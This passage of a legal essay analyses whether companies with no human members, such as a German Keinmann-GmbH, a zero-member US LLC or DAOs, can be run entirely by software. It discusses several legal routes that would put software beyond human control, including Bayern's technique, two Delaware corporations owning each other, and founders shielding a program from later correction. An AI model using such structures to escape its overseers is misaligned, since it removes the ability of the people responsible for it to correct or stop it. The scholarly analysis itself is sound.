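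In 2019 Bayern left the general dangers for another time. He takes them up in his book, where he remarks that if malicious AI takes over the world, it is unlikely to do so by buying houses. This misses LoPucki's point, which is about concealment and the lack of a human to punish. LoPucki's argument about crime is stronger than the one about human survival, because software dangerous enough to threaten humanity could presumably find a human accomplice or use a false name, as Bayern's own remarks on defying the law suggest.

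Some difficulties remain even if the software is harmless. Fraud ordinarily requires intent, and a company with no people in it may have none that a court can identify. Bayern concludes in the preface to *Autonomous Organizations* that private law should pay much less attention to intent. He also acknowledges the problem of dead-hand control, in which a founder's rules still govern a company decades later, after circumstances have changed. The remedies he considers include judicial dissolution and reformation, which is a court's power to rewrite a legal document. Both require somebody to bring the case, and under the uniform act the zero-member LLC has no member to ask for dissolution, which is the same problem as in the German foundation-law objection.

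Vermont authorised LLCs with blockchain-based governance in 2018, which Bayern cites as evidence that lawmakers welcome software in company management. Wyoming followed in 2021 with a law for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that hold assets and take decisions through programs on a blockchain. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022, and Utah created a separate legal form for DAOs in 2023. These laws allow software a formal role in running a company, but they were designed for groups of participants, not for companies that no longer have members. Wyoming's original act also required an algorithmically managed DAO to use programs that somebody could update, which is hard to reconcile with a founder's wish to put the software beyond anyone's control.

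Other laws deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a provision that also covers animals and natural features, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising such personhood. Neither law clearly covers Bayern's technique, because the legal person is the LLC and the software only determines what the LLC does. Ohio's House Bill 469 of 2025 comes closer because, as introduced, it would bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers, as well as from legal personhood. A founder could reply that the software holds no office and that the operating agreement merely adopts its output. A legislature that wanted to stop the technique would therefore do better to make the 90-day rule mandatory, although that would bind only companies formed in its own state.

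## German scholarship on companies run by autonomous systems, 2016 to 2026

By 2016 German lawyers had been arguing for a century about companies without shareholders, and for at least a decade about whether software and robots should have legal status. Bayern and colleagues found nobody who had connected the two debates. Their 2017 paper connected them in a few pages, alongside similar studies of Swiss and British law.

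They had two kinds of founder in mind. One wants to run an automated storage service like the one Bayern described in 2014. The other wants to preserve data for ever in an archive like the Internet Archive, and does not trust people to keep doing it. Neither needs an owner who might interfere later.

### The 2017 argument

Bayern and colleagues first describe how a GmbH can lose its only shareholder, for example by buying or inheriting the last share. They then address what they consider the main objection, that such a company cannot make decisions. They find this objection plausible in principle, but reply that software can decide, either by following fixed rules or by learning. They conclude that an autonomous system could make the company's decisions, with the company serving as its legal shell.

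They mistakenly believe that a sole shareholder must be a natural person, and so define a memberless company as one "without any natural persons as members". A wholly owned subsidiary of another company would fit that definition, even though it has a shareholder.

The weak step in the argument is the one from software that can decide to a company that can decide. A GmbH's bookkeeper may be able to judge whether the annual accounts are right, but the bookkeeper's approval is not a shareholders' resolution. The votes on the company's own shares are also dormant, and better software cannot revive them.

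Bayern and colleagues could rely on Bayern's premise that a company's internal rules can defer to a program. In Germany, the articles of association would have to provide for this, for example by binding an advisory board to the program's output. The articles are less convenient than an American operating agreement because a notary has to record them and anyone can read them in the commercial register. If the program learns or receives an update, a court might also ask whether the articles have in effect changed without the shareholders' resolution that an amendment needs. Software could therefore run most of the business, which addresses the practical worry about paralysis, but it could not do everything that shareholders do.

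The objection from foundation law remains largely unanswered. Bayern and colleagues mention it in one sentence and cite writers on both sides. Software does not resolve it, because a program cannot replace the official recognition and supervision that foundation law requires. The objection clearly applies to their own archive, which they call a "perpetual autonomous foundation". They later concede that a company whose founders have left may be unable to adapt. They also expect the programmers who maintain the system to gain influence over it, although company law gives programmers no role and therefore no duties.

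The prevailing German view is that a Keinmann-GmbH can exist only for a transitional period, which is a further difficulty for anyone who wants a permanent one. Burri, a co-author of the paper, asks in a summary of it, *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, whether an entrepreneur should be allowed to prolong a company's winding-up just to preserve an AI's legal shell. Automatic dissolution would threaten the archive at once, because a liquidator would have to sell the assets it needs.

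A shorter project might benefit more from the transition. The GmbH Act sets no deadline for completing a winding-up, and the company has no shareholders to complain about delay. But the company would have to disclose in its name that it was in liquidation, which tends to put off banks and suppliers, and a liquidator who deliberately stalled would be liable for the damage. A founder could therefore gain some time, but the archive needs the company to exist indefinitely.

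Bayern and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than in their section on German law. They conclude that German law does not categorically exclude housing an autonomous system in a GmbH, but that a human member must be present to "chaperone" it. This gives up most of the original argument, because a GmbH with a human member is not a Keinmann-GmbH.

German scholars also ask whether a company with no people in it, only software, could claim constitutional rights. The German Basic Law extends basic rights to legal persons as far as the nature of each right allows. A court could grant such a company the same rights as other companies, or protect its property but not its political speech. It could also grant the company no rights, on the ground that companies only have rights because people act through them. That argument would also deny rights to foundations, which have no members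 either, but German courts allow foundations to rely on basic rights.

### The human managing director

Even if the whole argument so far is accepted, section 6(2) of the GmbH Act still allows only a natural person to be a managing director. The rule matters more in a company without shareholders, because the managing director may be its only functioning organ. Software can draft every contract and recommend every decision, but a human has to represent the company and is liable for mistakes. In an ordinary GmbH, a director who carries out a lawful instruction from the shareholders is largely protected from claims by the company. In a Keinmann-GmbH nobody can give such an instruction, so a director who simply follows the program lacks this protection.

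Bayern and colleagues note that lawyers have challenged the rule on constitutional grounds because it bars legal persons from serving as managing director. The challenge does not look promising, since the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a similar rule in January 2016 that reserves the office of insolvency administrator for natural persons. Even a successful challenge would not let software itself hold the office of managing director, because software is not a legal person. It could let software in indirectly, because a founder could then try to appoint a zero-member LLC.

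Swiss law also requires humans on a company's governing body, and it forbids a company from owning all its own shares. A Swiss foundation has no members, but it needs human trustees and is under permanent state supervision. In Britain, a limited liability partnership would not end automatically if both its members left at the same time, but it could no longer file proper accounts, and a creditor could have it wound up.

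In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a response to Bayern from a Swiss law perspective, Häusermann suspects that people will be more interested in autonomous companies with human owners than in companies that nobody owns. A recent proposal by Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, fits this prediction. It would let an AI system operate through its own company, but under a holding company whose human controller can veto its decisions or shut it down.

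German company lawyers have since concentrated on whether the human-only rule should be kept. Ponßen (2024), in *Der Menschenvorbehalt* ("the human proviso"), defends the existing law. He argues that it reserves management for human beings because of their morality, and that its purpose is legitimacy, not efficiency. This is a sensible defence, since one based on efficiency would fail as soon as software managed companies better than people do. It also weakens the case for the obvious workaround of having a director sign whatever the software produces, which complies with section 6(2) but hardly serves the purpose Ponßen gives for it.

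The University of Münster's *Corporate law between anthropocentrism and self-driving corporation*, an outline of a current project, starts from the hypothesis that the legislature consciously reserved these offices for humans. It finds the same choice in the parallel rule for stock corporations. The result is plausible as a reading of current law, but the lawmakers may not have had machines in mind at all, since the obvious alternative to a "natural person" when they wrote the rule was another company.

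The same researchers ask how much a human board can leave to AI. They suggest that directors may sometimes have a duty to use it, if it is as reliable as human work but faster and cheaper. Directors would not need to understand how the system works internally, but they would have to check its proposals against their own experience. If that is right, a GmbH could come quite close to being run by software without any change in the law, though the human director would still have a real job.

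Karl Döding's dissertation considers what would happen if the legislature allowed AI to serve on the management board of a stock corporation, where all members must currently be human. The Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law summarises the dissertation in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026). Döding expects pressure for reform if other countries admit AI directors. But he finds that an AI director would not end the conflict between owners and managers, because it would move into the technology, where a controlling shareholder has the advantage. He also thinks that company law's existing means of steering managers would not work on an AI, and that lawmakers may have to address its development and training.

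A memberless company would have no controlling shareholder to exploit this advantage. The people who trained its software would still have shaped its aims, and no shareholder could correct those aims afterwards. Döding's point about training therefore matters more for a Keinmann-GmbH than for the companies he studies.

### Two Delaware corporations that own each other

The University of Münster researchers also think it at least conceivable that two American companies run by AI could escape human control altogether. They point out that a Delaware corporation can do without a board of directors, and that two Delaware corporations can own each other completely.

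However, the two corporations would be subject to Delaware's bar on circular voting, which Bayern's pair of LLCs avoids. Under section 160(c) of its General Corporation Law, a corporation's shares carry no vote while they belong to another corporation, if the first holds a majority of the second's voting shares. If A owns all of B and B owns all of A, no share in either company carries a vote. Both companies continue to exist, so the rule does not defeat the example. But nobody can elect directors or pass a stockholders' resolution to amend the charter, which leaves each company with much the same problem as a Keinmann-GmbH.

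The Münster example also needs a more careful account of the board. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, and a charter that dispenses with the board must give its powers to some other "person or persons". It is doubtful whether software counts as a person in this sense. A legal person should, so a founder could try giving the powers to an LLC whose operating agreement defers to the software. The example would then depend on Bayern's premise about operating agreements after all.

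### Proposals for a new kind of legal person

Much of the German literature on software and legal personality has little to do with using existing companies. Gunther Teubner proposed in 2006 that the law should recognize electronic agents as actors, and Jan-Erik Schirmer took up the question for robots in 2016. Both have argued for partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), which would give software only the capacities it needs for its task. A purchasing program, for example, could conclude contracts for its user but could not own a house. Bayern and colleagues describe Schirmer's article as largely normative, or mainly about what the law should be. A GmbH, by contrast, has full legal capacity as soon as it is registered, whatever software it uses.

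Hawighorst (2026), in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, states clearly that AI systems are currently objects in law, and that the "electronic person" the European Parliament suggested in 2017 for the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be new. She examines whether legal tradition, moral values or practical usefulness could justify creating it. Her position is consistent with the Keinmann-GmbH argument, in which the company is the legal person and the software remains its property. But it means that anyone who wants the software itself to have rights must persuade the legislature.

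Kleiner's *Die elektronische Person* (2021) also proposes new law. He believes existing rules cannot fully deal with the declarations and actions of autonomous systems, and designs a registered electronic person to which the law could attribute them. He covers a "GmbH solution" under current law in only about a page before turning to reform. Someone can hold and transfer a right in his electronic person, so it resembles a company with an owner more than a Keinmann-GmbH.

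*Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht* (Linardatos 2021) contains the most elaborate of these proposals. It opens with a parable from 1908 in which philosophers see an electric tram for the first time and argue about where the horse is. A schoolboy tells them that force moves a carriage and that a horse is only one source of it. Linardatos uses the story to criticize lawyers who press new technology into old categories. The story would support Hachenburg's side of the Keinmann dispute equally well if members are only one way of providing what a company needs.

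Linardatos also defends Savigny against the charge that his theory excludes machines. Savigny let the state create legal persons, so a machine would need only an act of the state to become one. Linardatos therefore drafts a statute that combines official permission with fixed conditions, including registration and a fund or insurance to pay for damage. This answers the foundation-law objection better than Bayern and colleagues do, because an authority would examine the new legal person before it came into existence. Linardatos wrote the book at the chair of Georg Bitter, the commentator who would treat a GmbH's purchase of its last share as void.

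Few German authors have answered the 2017 argument directly. Mienert's dissertation, *Dezentrale autonome Organisationen (DAOs) und Gesellschaftsrecht* (2022), comes closest. Florian Möslein, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, supervised it. Mienert considers the Keinmann-GmbH as a possible exception when he asks whether a DAO could be a GmbH. He concludes that DAOs cannot yet meet the requirements of the German corporate forms and so fall under partnership law. An investment DAO would usually be a civil-law partnership (GbR), and one that ran a hotel would be a commercial partnership (oHG).

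This result is very bad for a founder because partners in both forms are personally liable for the partnership's debts, so the people behind the program would have to pay them. Software with no people behind it could not use either form, since a partnership needs at least two partners. Mienert goes on to call for legislation creating a new company form for blockchain organisations.

### Would Germany recognise a zero-member LLC?

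A founder could also try forming the company in America and using it in Germany, but Bayern and colleagues leave open whether this would work. They suspect that countries recognise each other's companies on the assumption that the legal form and its uses are familiar, and a zero-member LLC run by software would be unfamiliar in both respects.

For companies from outside the European Union, German courts generally apply the law of the place where the company has its real headquarters, which would be fatal to an American LLC run from Munich. But a 1954 treaty of friendship requires Germany to recognise companies formed under American law. The Federal Court of Justice confirmed in 2003 that this holds wherever the headquarters are, and added in 2004 that if a genuine link with the United States is needed, modest business there is enough. The law of the state where the LLC was formed should then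 determine whether it can exist without members.

A German court could still resist this result. The treaty covers corporations, partnerships, companies and "other associations", and a judge might hold that an entity with no members is not an association of any kind. This is the old membership objection, and it is no more convincing under the treaty than under the GmbH Act. A court would be more likely to invoke public policy, reasoning that the company evades foundation law, but German courts use that exception sparingly.

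If a German court refused to recognize a zero-member LLC, it would also have to find someone else to hold the company's assets and answer for its debts. When a foreign company falls under German law and does not qualify as a German company, the courts usually treat it as a partnership, or treat its only owner as a sole trader, but a zero-member LLC has neither partners nor an owner. If creditors were waiting to be paid, accepting that the LLC exists would probably be simpler.

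If Germany did recognise the LLC, the founder would not need a Keinmann-GmbH. The LLC could hold the only share in an ordinary GmbH. Bayern and colleagues do not consider this route, perhaps because they thought the sole shareholder had to be human. Through its representatives, the LLC could approve the accounts, amend the articles and dismiss the managing director, as its software determined. The GmbH would have a shareholder, so it would not go into dissolution under any of the German views. Its managing director would still have to be human, but the LLC could give that person binding instructions. The foundation-law objection would apply to the LLC instead, and German foundation authorities have no power to supervise an American company.
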